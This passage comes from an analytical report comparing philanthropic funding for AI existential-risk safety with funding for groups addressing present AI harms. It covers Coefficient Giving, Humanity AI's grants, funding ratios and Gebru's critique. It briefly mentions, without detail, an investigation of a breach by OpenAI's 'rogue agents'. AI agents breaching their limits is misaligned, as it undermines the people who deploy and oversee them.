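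The investments could also bias grantees against Anthropic's competitors. Redwood investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents while depending on a grantmaker whose main donors had invested in Anthropic. OpenAI chose Redwood anyway, which suggests it was not very worried about this, and there is no sign that the funding affected the findings.

Personal ties are common in a field this small. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many staff members are active in, or close to, communities that benefit from its grants, and says the organization aims to handle such cases openly and fairly. Berger disclosed in his letter that his wife joined MATS, a Coefficient grantee, in December 2025. Open Philanthropy's page on CSET says that Helen Toner, a member of the founding team, previously worked for Open Philanthropy. Readers can give less weight to a decision when a tie is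 disclosed, but they can't see which applications lost out to a better-connected group.

Future gifts from Anthropic's employees raise a similar problem for nonprofits that check the company's safety claims. The Responsible Scaling Policy recommends independent reviewers and requires them to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky has noted that the company's employees could be a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviews. These donations would give a reviewer a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's staff, even though they would not give it shares in the company. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, who try to direct donations where they do the most good, warns that Anthropic's staff could become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee the company.

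Some nonprofits have rules against this. METR, which tests whether AI models have dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI does accept money from AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have no published policy on gifts from employees of the leading companies.

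## Humanity AI and the earlier joint funds

Coefficient Giving can commit more than $1 billion in a year because one couple supplies most of its money. None of the foundations that fund AI harms organizations appears to spend close to that much on AI. Several of them have tried giving jointly since 2017. Their largest joint effort is Humanity AI, which ten US foundations launched in October 2025 with a pledge of $500 million over five years. Public announcements so far cover about $28 million of that pledge.

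### The 2017 fund for AI ethics

In January 2017 five donors created the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund to bring the humanities and social sciences into the development of AI. The fund totaled $27 million, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). GeekWire reported that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network contributed $10 million each. The Knight Foundation added $5 million, and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and the investor James Pallotta gave $1 million each. At least 74% of the money therefore came from fortunes made in technology, a much larger share than DAIR or AJL later received from such donors.

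The fund awarded $7.6 million in its first round, in 2017, and $5.9 million (78%) of that went to its two anchor institutions, the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, according to the MIT Media Lab. The round focused on media, criminal justice and self-driving vehicles.

This is the only joint pledge that outsiders can roughly check against later receipts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023) reported that the initiative received $26 million from 2017 to 2022. The article's donor list omits Pallotta, whose $1 million would explain the difference between the pledge and the receipts.

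### The 2023 pledge of $200 million

On November 1, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that ten foundations were putting more than $200 million into AI in the public interest. It is unclear how much of this money was new, because the participants described it differently. The Mozilla Foundation (2023) said it was joining a coalition "to invest $200 million". The White House said the foundations had "collectively committed" the money, and their joint statement, MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, described them as "collectively contributing" it. But Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* said the ten already "have $200 million invested in this field".

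Press coverage repeated the confusion. *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* (Beasley, 2023) first describes the $200 million as money the coalition will invest, then reports that the foundations had already invested it and had not yet said how much more they would spend. The second version is more specific and matches Open Society's wording, so the pledge was probably a total of past and current grants, plus a promise to coordinate future ones.

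The foundations also promised to meet in 2024 to review progress. There seems to be no public report of that meeting and no later count of the $200 million. One identifiable result is a $30 million fund from the Omidyar Network. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing Axios, described it as the first from a member of the group. Ford told Beasley that it wanted to persuade other funders to give AI nonprofits general support for several years at a time, as it mostly did itself.

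Six of the ten foundations later helped start Humanity AI: Ford, MacArthur, Kapor, Mozilla, Omidyar and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Open Society Foundations, Democracy Fund, the Heising-Simons Foundation and the Wallace Global Fund did not. The first three of these have funded DAIR or AJL, so the new coalition lacks some donors that have supported AI harms organizations. Its other founding members are the Mellon Foundation, which funds the humanities; the Lumina Foundation, which funds education; the Doris Duke Foundation; and the Siegel Family Endowment.

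### Current AI

Governments, technology companies and foundations fund Current AI, which launched at a summit in Paris in February 2025 with $400 million. According to Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), the money comes from backers including the French government, Google, the software company Salesforce, the MacArthur Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The MacArthur Foundation says the partners hope to raise $2.5 billion over five years, so the initial sum is 16% of the target.

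The partnership plans to open up datasets and invest in open-source tools, which Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, describes as "public goods" in AI. This work is closer to building AI than to investigating the harms it causes. Google's contribution would also be a problem under AI Now's rule. MacArthur, which funds DAIR, was willing to give alongside a company that Gebru has criticized.

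### How Humanity AI works

MacArthur and the Omidyar Network co-chair Humanity AI, according to Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025). None of the ten founders is a technology company, although several are foundations whose fortunes came from technology. The coalition works on democracy, education, humanities and culture, labor and the economy, and security. Each member must make grants on at least one of these issues, according to the Associated Press' *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence with $500 million*.

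"Security" here is mostly about present harms. The MacArthur Foundation gives driverless cars and automated credit decisions as examples, while the Omidyar Network mentions risks to sectors such as climate and energy. Neither refers to human extinction or AI systems escaping control. Both want to hold the people who build and deploy AI to the highest standards, an aim many AI safety groups share.

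Members began making aligned grants in fall 2025, with input from one another, according to Fast Company's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors (RPA), a nonprofit that manages giving for other donors, runs the pooled fund and is Humanity AI's fiscal sponsor.

Humanity AI appointed its first executive director, Beth Goldberg, in July 2026, more than two months after it announced its first pooled grants. Goldberg had spent eight years leading research and development at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds free and open-source technology, according to Omidyar Network's *Beth Goldberg, Leader in Public Interest Technology and Civil Society* (2026).

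### How much of the $500 million is new

MacArthur has described the pledge as "more than $500 million in new investments", but the members have not published what they were spending on AI before, so "new" could mean either new awards or an increase in spending. For example, a foundation that raises its AI grantmaking from $8 million a year to $10 million will make $50 million in new awards over five years, but only $10 million of that is an increase.

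For example, Ford approved its latest grant for AJL in October 2025, the month Humanity AI launched. It is unclear whether Ford counts this grant toward the pledge. If it does, the full $710,144 would be treated as new investment, even though the grant was worth less per year than the previous one.

The pledge is also modest compared with the members' wealth. It averages $100 million a year, or $10 million for each of the ten members, although actual contributions are probably very unequal. For Ford, $10 million would be about 1.3% of the minimum it must spend each year. For MacArthur, whose assets of about $9 billion imply a minimum of roughly $440 million, it would be 2.3%. Large foundations could reach these amounts partly by relabeling grants they would have made anyway, though there is no evidence that they have.

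Even a real increase in AI grants may not raise total charitable giving. A foundation that spends close to its legal minimum can pay for more AI work by cutting another program.

The length of a pledge also affects how large it looks. In July 2025 a group including the Gates Foundation and Ballmer Group announced $1 billion for AI tools to help public defenders, social workers and others who assist vulnerable Americans. That is twice Humanity AI's total, but the group will spend it over 15 years, or about $67 million a year.

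### Who checks the total

Nobody outside the coalition seems to be checking the $500 million commitment. Goldberg's job includes overseeing all of it, but Humanity AI has not published a running total, a list of aligned grants or the amount each member promised. It also welcomes new funders but has not said whether their grants would count toward the $500 million or add to it.

Tax returns would only partly help, because foundations don't have to identify the grants they count toward Humanity AI. RPA's return combines the pooled fund with the many other projects RPA manages. Unless the members publish lists of these grants, an outsider would have to go through ten foundations' grants and guess which ones count.

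The pooled part is easier to track. In May 2026 Humanity AI announced $18 million in pooled grants, or 3.6% of the pledge, with $8 million for named organizations and $10 million for an open call later in the year. Members may have paid more than this into the fund, since grant announcements don't show how much money remains in it.

### The first pooled grants

The Ford Foundation published the fullest list of the May 2026 grants:

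| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | $500,000 | Policy research on AI's effects on labor, climate and government |
| Center for Democracy and Technology | $500,000 | Civil rights advocacy |
| Center on Resilience & Digital Justice | $500,000 | Accountability and repair for digital and AI harms |
| Council on Foreign Relations | $500,000 | Policy analysis and public discussion of AI |
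| DAIR | $500,000 | Connecting community-driven researchers |
| Kinfolk Tech | $500,000 | Art and technology about collective memory |
| Partnership on AI | $500,000 | Research across companies, nonprofits and universities |
| Pulitzer Center | $500,000 | Training and support for journalists who cover AI |
| Student Defense | $500,000 | Guidance for colleges that adopt AI |
| TechEquity | $500,000 | Holding technology companies accountable for economic harm |
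| AI Civics | $3,000,000 | Giving communities a voice in how AI is built and used |
| **Total** | **$8,000,000** | |

Ford's release refers to 12 grantee organizations but lists only ten grants of $500,000 each. The other two organizations are probably Data & Society, which leads AI Civics, and its partner, the Digital Public Library of America. The ten grants come to $5 million, and the total reaches $8 million only if AI Civics is included.

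Some accounts get this wrong. According to a Granted AI blog post, the $8 million goes to 12 groups at $500,000 each, with "a further $3 million" for AI Civics. But 12 grants of that size total $6 million, and counting AI Civics separately from the $8 million would raise the total announced in May from $18 million to $21 million.

Other members' announcements can also mislead because they name fewer recipients. The Mellon Foundation's version of the release lists nine of the $500,000 grants, and the Omidyar Network's lists seven and omits DAIR. Both describe these as "among" the recipients, so they don't contradict Ford's list. Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?* repeats the figure of 12 but names the same ten organizations as Ford.

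AI Civics received $3 million, or 37.5% of the money. Its first phase will bring people together in public libraries across the country to discuss AI. The split of the grant between Data & Society and the Digital Public Library of America is not public.

The recipients differ widely in their focus and in their ties to the technology industry. AI Now refuses corporate money and the Partnership on AI depends partly on it, yet both received the same amount from the same fund. The Partnership on AI (2026) says it is working on how to assess AI agents early in their development, on workers' incomes, and on telling real content from fake. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign policy think tank, received its grant to analyze AI issues facing the United States and the world.

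The share of this round that counts as funding for AI harms organizations depends on which grants are included. AI Now, DAIR, TechEquity, the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice and the Center for Democracy and Technology together received $2.5 million, or 31% of the round. Counting AI Civics, because Data & Society leads it, raises the share to 69%. The lower figure probably better reflects what such organizations can spend on their own investigations, since AI Civics is a libraries program meant mainly for public discussion of AI.

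### The open call

The May recipients did not come from an open competition. Humanity AI launched its first on September 10, 2026, with applications due by October 21 (Humanity AI, 2026). It had announced no winners by early December.

Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) offers grants of $75,000 to $1 million, so the $10 million could fund between ten and 133 awards. The call divides grants into three tiers, with boundaries at $150,000 and $500,000, but reserves no fixed amount for any tier. The lowest tier is meant for small pilots and individuals working through a fiscal sponsor, and the highest for coalitions or projects with large technical costs. If every grant lasted the maximum three years, the $10 million would support about $3.3 million of work a year. Humanity AI plans to pay grants at the start of the term where it can, so small organizations would not have to wait for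 installments.

Projects must concern education, labor and the economy, or the humanities, arts and culture. The call excludes the coalition's other two issues, democracy and security. The people most affected by a technology must also set the project's goals and lead the work. Humanity AI's examples include teachers writing rules for AI in schools and workers challenging surveillance on the job. If a project uses AI, models that anyone can download or modify have priority over closed ones.

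Humanity AI's call excludes projects that mainly teach people to use AI or promote its adoption. The OpenAI Foundation's October round of community grants was five times as large and had nearly the opposite emphasis.

Humanity AI also excludes projects that are mainly research and don't advance community leadership and action, which limits what organizations like DAIR can propose. Raesetje Sefala's dataset on segregation in South Africa would probably be ineligible both for this reason and because the call requires a focus on communities in the United States. DAIR could still apply to build a dataset with American workers, because Humanity AI gives datasets made with people's consent as an example of technical work it would fund.

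The terms may suit AJL better because they cover both audits of AI systems and art that challenges those systems, and AJL does both. The lead applicant must be a registered charity, so AJL would need to apply through its fiscal sponsor.

### MacArthur's aligned grants

Only one member, the MacArthur Foundation, has described its aligned grants in detail. It announced $10 million for eight recipients. AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics received $2 million each. New America, the Pulitzer Center and the Washington Center for Equitable Growth received $1 million each. Data & Society and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group received $500,000 each.

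Most of this money went to think tanks and other institutions that study AI in general. Brookings, for example, will help decision-makers understand how AI is changing society, and the London School of Economics will hold a global forum on AI and social science. The two recipients that most clearly count as AI harms organizations, AI Now and Data & Society, together received $2.5 million, or 25% of the total. Including the Pulitzer Center's $1 million would raise the share to 35%.

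AI Now, Data & Society and the Pulitzer Center also received awards in the May round. AI Now's two awards total $2.5 million and the Pulitzer Center's $1.5 million. The pooled fund has therefore so far given additional money to some organizations that a co-chair already supported, as well as funding others. MacArthur had also funded the Pulitzer Center before making its aligned grant. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, told the Associated Press that the foundation was increasing its grant to the center as part of Humanity AI.

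None of MacArthur's $10 million went to the pooled fund, so its grants and the pooled ones can be added without counting the same dollars twice:

| Grants | Amount | Share of pledge | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled grants, May 2026 | $8 million | 1.6% | Awarded |
| Open call | $10 million | 2.0% | Recipients not announced |
| MacArthur's aligned grants | $10 million | 2.0% | Awarded |
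| **Total** | **$28 million** | **5.6%** | |

Humanity AI is almost 14 months into its five years. At an even pace, it would have awarded about $115 million by now, roughly four times the total in the table. But the table leaves out nine members' aligned grants, so the gap doesn't mean that Humanity AI is behind. If each of the nine had also awarded $10 million, the total would be $118 million, slightly ahead of that pace. However, MacArthur is one of the larger members and a co-chair, and some of the others may have given much less.

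The Associated Press also named the National Black Tech Ecosystem Association and a civil rights project at Howard University's law school as early grantees. Fast Company reported plans to fund the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which defends data privacy, and the Berkeley Labor Center, which trains union organizers and studies AI's effects on work. Neither account gives amounts. None of the four is on MacArthur's list or among the pooled grants, so any money they received probably came from other members or from grants that MacArthur did not list.

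### Criticism of the coalition

Fast Company pointed out that Humanity AI's $500 million is a quarter of what Thinking Machines Lab, a single AI startup, raised in its first funding round. Palfrey accepts that foundations can't compete with the industry's money, and told the magazine that MacArthur would fall far short even if it put all its assets into AI. In an essay on the AI arms race, he gives this as a reason for foundations to work together. Michele Jawando, who leads the Omidyar Network, says the fund's purpose is to bring more people into decisions about AI.

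This answer is reasonable, since a lawsuit or a policy report costs far less than training a large AI model and could affect a whole industry. But it is hard to measure whether a conversation has become broader, and the coalition has not set public targets for judging whether $500 million had that effect.

Conservatives have objected to the funders' politics. The Daily Caller News Foundation described several backers of the 2023 pledge as "left-wing megadonors" and emphasized their work with the White House. That pledge adopted five priorities that Harris had chosen. Humanity AI chose its own priorities and launched without a government partner, so the complaint applies to it less directly. It still disagrees with the Trump administration on regulation. Jawando told the Associated Press that the administration's rollbacks of rules were one reason civil society needed more money.

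The coalition's ties to technology companies could trouble AI harms organizations more. Its director, Goldberg, came from Google, and it funds Partnership on AI. The Omidyar Network presents Goldberg's experience as a way to connect communities with the technology industry, and notes that she worked on human rights at the nonprofits Article 19 and Freedom House before joining Google. Google has no known power over the fund's money, so these ties are much weaker than the OpenAI Foundation's.

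Another weakness is Humanity AI's focus on the United States. It describes itself as supporting US-based efforts, and its open call is only for American communities. Palfrey argues in his essay that foundations must make a conscious effort to support work outside the United States, because AI affects the whole world and American law has a poor record of protecting marginalized people from new technology. MacArthur's grant to the London School of Economics is an exception, but it went to a wealthy university in another rich country. DAIR will still have to rely mostly on unrestricted grants or find other funders for its work on African languages.

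## How large the gap is

AI existential-risk funding is anywhere from less than twice to 325 times as large as funding for work on present harms, depending on the comparison. The best year to compare is 2025, the latest with full-year figures. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from an online grantmaking platform, reports that Coefficient Giving made 232 AI safety grants that year, worth $409 million. Both figures are slightly higher than in the digest's mid-2026 edition because Coefficient keeps publishing backdated grants.

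### One organization and a whole field

DAIR's documented awards total about $6.3 million over five years, an average of $1.26 million a year. Coefficient's total for 2025 alone is 65 times the five-year sum and 325 times the annual average. It is 200 times the $2.05 million that Ford and MacArthur awarded DAIR in 2025.

The arithmetic is right each time, but the comparison is misleading because DAIR is a single recipient and Coefficient supports a whole field. The same method can produce a gap in the other direction. EleutherAI, a nonprofit lab that studies how AI systems make decisions and has received Open Philanthropy grants, had an annual budget of under $3 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025). Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, more than 33 times as much, but that doesn't mean present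 harms attract more money than existential risk.

### Organizations

The table compares Coefficient's support for three AI safety nonprofits, including the training organization BlueDot Impact, with the finances of three AI harms organizations.

| Organization | Basis of the figure | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years from Coefficient | Over $35 million |
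| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years from Coefficient | $22.7 million |
| BlueDot Impact | $25.6 million for three years from Coefficient | $8.5 million |
| Data & Society | Total spending in 2024 | $5.9 million |
| DAIR | Documented and estimated awards over five years | $1.3 million to $1.6 million |
| AJL | Current Ford and MacArthur grants | $0.6 million |

Redwood's latest grant is about six times Data & Society's annual spending and 22 to 28 times DAIR's average income. Epoch's is almost four times Data & Society's annual spending, and BlueDot's is about 1.4 times. These ratios leave out any other income the safety groups have. BlueDot's chief executive, for example, says it has raised $71 million in total.

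However, Redwood and Epoch are among Coefficient's largest grantees, and their biggest grants are recent. Over the previous four years, Coefficient gave Epoch less than $8.5 million a year, under 1.5 times what Data & Society spent in 2024. Most of the gap between Epoch and Data & Society therefore opened in 2026.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, is closer to the middle of the field. It secured over $30 million in commitments from several funders during 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Spread over three years, that would be about $10 million a year, or 1.7 times Data & Society's spending. AI Now's two latest known awards total $2.5 million, but their lengths are unknown, so they can't be converted to an annual figure.

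The Data & Society numbers come from tax-return data on the website Siviq. The institute's revenue rose from $3.3 million in 2022 to $5.9 million in 2023, while its spending rose only from $5.3 million to $5.5 million. Charities often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the funder promises it, so spending is the steadier measure of size.

Data & Society also has to raise its money from many more funders. It lists 16 for 2024, including the Open Society Foundations, the Omidyar Network and the National Science Foundation. If they had provided all of its revenue that year, the average contribution would have been about $370,000. Redwood's latest Coefficient grant is worth almost 100 times that amount per year.

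Part of the difference reflects the higher costs of technical safety research, which can require a lot of computing power and researchers whom AI companies also want to hire. Coefficient Giving says it often encourages its strongest grantees to budget more for computing and salaries. A safety lab with six times Data & Society's income therefore probably employs fewer than six times as many people.

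### Grants

The gap between individual grants is much smaller. Coefficient's average grant in 2025 was about $1.76 million ($409 million across 232 grants). That is 1.4 times DAIR's largest known award ($1.25 million from Ford), 2.2 times DAIR's average award ($788,000), and 4.9 times AJL's average ($359,000).

A few very large grants raise Coefficient's average, so the median is a better guide to a typical grant. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put Open Philanthropy's median AI safety grant at $257,000. AJL's median award is almost the same, at $250,000, and DAIR's is much higher, at $900,000. The overview's figure covers earlier years, so Coefficient's current median may be higher.

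Coefficient Giving's average technical AI safety grant is also close in size to DAIR's average award, though slightly smaller. Coefficient reports $157 million for more than 200 such grants in 2025, an average of less than $785,000.

The difference in total funding comes mostly from the number of grants and from a few very large ones. Most of Coefficient's catastrophic-risk grants over $20 million date from 2026. When Manifund last counted, Coefficient's public database listed 88 grants from AI-related funds for 2026, averaging $3.3 million. These figures omit $160 million for Resolution and a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood. The largest grant in Humanity AI's first round was $3 million, for AI Civics.

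### Fields

Coefficient's 2025 total is 4.1 times Humanity AI's average of $100 million a year. The other safety funders in Manifund's digest gave about $157 million in 2025, which brings the safety total to $566 million, or 5.7 times Humanity AI's average. Of that $157 million, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Macroscopic gave $125 million. Another $15 million came from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools several donors' money for urgent projects.

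The safety total is approximate and may count some money twice. Removing all of Longview's $60 million would lower the total to $506 million. But the total leaves out the Astralis Foundation, which made more than $30 million in grants in its first 18 months, because its 2025 figure is not public. It also omits $7 million in grants from the Future of Life Institute.

The harms-side figure of $100 million a year is a pledge. Humanity AI's pooled fund and MacArthur have awarded $18 million to named recipients, while Coefficient committed almost 20 times as much, $352 million, to AI safety in August 2026 alone. That ratio overstates the gap between the fields, because it leaves out nine coalition members' own grants and every harms-side funder outside the coalition.

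### Harms-side funders outside Humanity AI

The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation has the largest published total of these funders. Its *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* reports $75.8 million for 149 grants in 2025. Its giving grew 3% from the $73.5 million reported in its *Redefining AI Innovation With Social Purpose* (2024), while Coefficient's AI safety commitments more than doubled.

Most of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's money helps people use AI. The foundation gave $700,000 for a tool that estimates HIV patients' risk in Nigeria and $122,500 to detect beetle attacks on giant sequoias. Judging by the purposes in the announcement and the foundation's *Our Grants*, at least 12 of the 2025 grants went to groups that challenge present harms or work on rules for AI. They total about $4.6 million, or 6% of that year's grant money. Of that, the American Civil Liberties Union's foundation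 received $500,000 for policy analysis and tests for online discrimination, and TechTonic Justice received $250,000 to help low-income communities influence how institutions use AI.

In Europe, several foundations pool money through the European AI & Society Fund. Its grantees have fought for legal protection from discrimination and biometric surveillance and have opposed new data centers. The fund has awarded €13.6 million since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Its new grants came to €3.5 million in 2024, according to its *Our impact in 2024*. Granted's *1,000+ Opportunities*, a listing for grant seekers, lists €4 million (roughly $4.5 million) for 2025.

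Adding the European fund's money to Humanity AI's could count some of it twice. The Ford Foundation gave the European fund $450,000 for the three years from June 2025, and it may also count that grant toward Humanity AI, but the overlap would be only $150,000 a year.

The Open Society Foundations don't appear to publish a total for AI. The best clue is their 2023 statement that ten funders had $200 million invested in the field. If the ten had invested equally, each share would be $20 million, or $5 million a year if the investments covered four years. Both assumptions could easily be wrong, because the funders differ greatly in size and the foundations didn't specify a period.

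Adding McGovern's rights and policy grants, the European fund and Open Society, each rounded to $5 million a year, raises the total for AI harms from Humanity AI's $100 million to $115 million. The combined funding from all the listed safety funders is then 4.9 times that total, down from 5.7. Other supporters of AI harms organizations, such as the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Heising-Simons Foundation, are not included because their AI totals are not known.

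### Broader and narrower definitions

AI harms organizations have received $5 million, or 28%, of the $18 million in Humanity AI money that the pooled fund and MacArthur have awarded to named recipients. If the rest of the pledge is divided the same way, these organizations will receive $28 million a year.

The next table starts with that $28 million and adds broader kinds of work one at a time. McGovern's AI education grants, counted as those that mention AI literacy or fluency, total at least $6.6 million. The last two additions are the OpenAI Foundation's $40.5 million in community grants from December 2025 and the Gates and Ballmer group's $1 billion over 15 years for AI tools.

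| Addition to the harms side | Running total per year | Ratio for Coefficient alone ($409 million) | Ratio for all listed safety funders ($566 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI harms organizations' share of Humanity AI | $28 million | 15 | 20 |
| Rights and policy work outside Humanity AI | $43 million | 9.5 | 13 |
| The rest of Humanity AI | $115 million | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| McGovern's AI education grants | $122 million | 3.4 | 4.6 |
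| McGovern's other grants | $186 million | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI Foundation community grants | $227 million | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Gates and Ballmer group | $293 million | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The ratio drops most when all of Humanity AI is counted, which includes think tanks, journalism and library discussions as well as investigations of harm. Adding AI education hardly changes the ratio. The funding looks almost balanced only when "AI for good" is also included, which means using AI for health, climate or social services. That work may be valuable, but an HIV tool or a jazz archive has little to do with opposing the harms of AI. Including it also counts OpenAI's charity together with organizations that criticize OpenAI.

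The gap is also smaller under a narrower definition of AI safety. Counting only Coefficient's technical research, and leaving out governance, security and training, reduces its total from $409 million to $157 million. That is 3.7 times the $43 million for harms, rights and policy work, or 1.4 times the $115 million that includes all of Humanity AI. This comparison defines safety more strictly than harms, since it excludes policy work from the safety total but keeps it in the harms total.

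Counting biosecurity funding as safety funding would change the ratio less. Coefficient gave $65 million for biosecurity in 2025, which would raise the safety total from $566 million to $631 million. The ratio would rise from 13 to 15 with the narrower harms total, and from 4.9 to 5.5 with the broader one. Some of the biosecurity money may already be in the $409 million, which includes $85 million from a general catastrophic-risk fund.

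Some grants could count as funding for either AI harms or existential risk. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, has given $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, according to the foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. The dialogues bring scientists together to reduce risks from AI. If Packard counts this grant toward its pledge, the harms total includes money for AI safety. McGovern's $400,000 to the Institute for Security and Technology, for work on risks from advancing language models, is similarly hard to classify.

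### Independent counts

No independent count seems to cover both fields. The closest is Trace, a Manifund database that mainly records AI safety funding. In November 2026, it listed $3.5 billion from more than 800 funders. It covers more than 4,900 grants going back to 2007.

Manifund's Trace draws on Coefficient's database, other safety funders' records and some tax filings. Manifund doesn't name Ford's or MacArthur's grant databases as sources, so Trace can't be used to calculate a fair ratio of AI existential-risk funding to AI harms funding. Manifund also uses AI to sort most grants by cause and roughly estimates donations from funders that don't report them.

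The Chronicle of Philanthropy wrote in early 2025 that only "a tiny sliver" of philanthropy went to technology governance, but gave no figure. The description fits both AI safety and work on AI harms. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient's Alexander Berger has said that $40 billion a year would be less than a tenth of US philanthropy, which puts the total above $400 billion a year. The $566 million for AI safety and $115 million for work on AI harms together are less than 0.2% of that.

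### The gap in 2026

The gap is probably growing. Manifund's forecasts for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion for AI safety, more than three times the 2025 total. If funding for AI harms organizations stayed at $43 million to $115 million a year, AI safety would receive 16 to 43 times as much.

These forecasts are uncertain. Manifund has cut its estimate for Longview from $350 million to $200 million and raised its estimate for the Survival and Flourishing Fund from $30 million to $64 million. Its $250 million estimate for the OpenAI Foundation is still a guess, because the foundation had not published its AI resilience grants by November.

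Coefficient's expected $1 billion for AI safety is also hard to reconcile with its other plans. The Next Web reports that Coefficient will give roughly half of its $2 billion in 2026 grants to health charities that GiveWell recommends. If AI safety receives the other half, nothing remains for biosecurity or farm animals. Some of these figures may cover several years of payments, in which case the gap in what nonprofits can spend will grow more slowly than the gap in awards.

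### The likeliest range

A reasonable estimate is that AI existential-risk funding in 2025 was five to 13 times as large as funding for work on present harms. Both ratios use the $566 million safety total. The lower ratio includes all of Humanity AI's average annual pledge, while the higher one includes only the share that AI harms organizations would receive if its later grants resembled the first $18 million. Both present-harms totals also include $15 million from other funders, of which $5 million is a guess for Open Society.

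The $43 million estimate used to calculate the higher ratio is probably too low. It would pay for only about seven organizations the size of Data & Society, and it omits several foundations known to support this work. Including another $20 million a year from them would reduce the ratio from 13 to 9.

The $115 million used to calculate the lower ratio may be too high for 2025, since Humanity AI launched only in October of that year. The estimate also assumes that Humanity AI's members will keep their pledge and spend it evenly over five years.

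## Whether existential-risk money comes at the expense of present harms

Critics of AI existential-risk funding make three claims. They say the division of funding is unjust, because AI already hurts people while most of the money goes toward preventing a danger that may never arrive. They also say that attention or money for existential risk reduces what goes to present harms. Finally, they say the money influences which questions researchers and governments treat as serious.

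Existential-risk funding could exceed AI harms funding, take money from it, or draw political attention away from present harms, and any of these could be true without the others. If Coefficient Giving closed its AI program and spent the money on malaria, AI safety would lose 72% of its 2025 funding and the split would look much fairer, but DAIR would receive no more money. An unequal split is therefore not evidence that existential-risk funding takes money from work on present harms. A funder could also change what Congress talks about without any AI harms organization losing a grant.

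### Gebru's 2022 essay

Timnit Gebru made the case against this funding in an opinion essay on November 30, 2022, WIRED's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022). Her argument has five steps:

1. Billionaires associated with effective altruism have committed large sums to preventing an AI apocalypse.
2. The money supports companies, research institutes, think tanks and student groups that share this goal.
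3. Research priorities follow the funding.
4. OpenAI, founded to build "beneficial" AI, started a race to build larger and larger models.
5. These models harm marginalized people now, for example by producing hateful text and disinformation.

The donors she names are Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin, Ben Delo, Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel, Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried. A Washington Post article, reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), lists all of them except Delo and Thiel. According to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Thiel was the lead donor to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the first investor in DeepMind.

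Gebru's largest figure is the $1 billion that Musk, Thiel and others pledged to OpenAI in 2015. She also says that Anthropic raised $704 million, mostly from effective altruist billionaires. "Mostly" is right, since the $500 million stake of Bankman-Fried's company FTX was 71% of the total. But the investors were buying shares, so the figure doesn't measure charitable giving. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2017 totaled $336 million, less than half of what Anthropic raised.

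Gebru gives no data for the third step, that researchers follow money. The claim is plausible, but Abdalla and Abdalla had the same difficulty proving it about company grants to universities.

The fourth step is partly right. Safety donors may have helped start the race, but commercial investors had their own reasons to continue it. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, but Microsoft later invested $13 billion, more than 400 times as much, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Two of the harmful systems Gebru describes came from Meta and Stability AI, and she doesn't connect either company to an effective altruist donor.

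In the essay, Gebru objects mainly to what the money paid for. She does not claim that any foundation turned down an AI harms organization because of existential risk. She came closer to the diversion claim in 2023, when she told The Washington Post that "the conversation is just hijacked."

On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who posted a copy of the essay suggested creating a database of misinformation about effective altruism. Another user dismissed such articles as bad-faith attacks but thought a database would waste time. In a longer reply, a user agreed that current AI harms marginalized communities, but denied that donors' financial interests had captured safety research. The user wrote that the best way to prove Gebru wrong would be to work on the problems she had raised, such as the exploitation of data workers, but neither this user nor the others examined her figures.

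Gebru has since broadened the argument. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* promotes the essay alongside a paper linking the pursuit of human-level AI to eugenics and to a group of ideologies including effective altruism.

### Five kinds of evidence

A study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023 examined whether present harms received less attention or money after existential risk became headline news that spring. Prominent researchers had called for a pause in AI development, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about the technology. The study concluded that present harms probably had not lost attention or money. Its author, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, describes each line of evidence as weak on its own.

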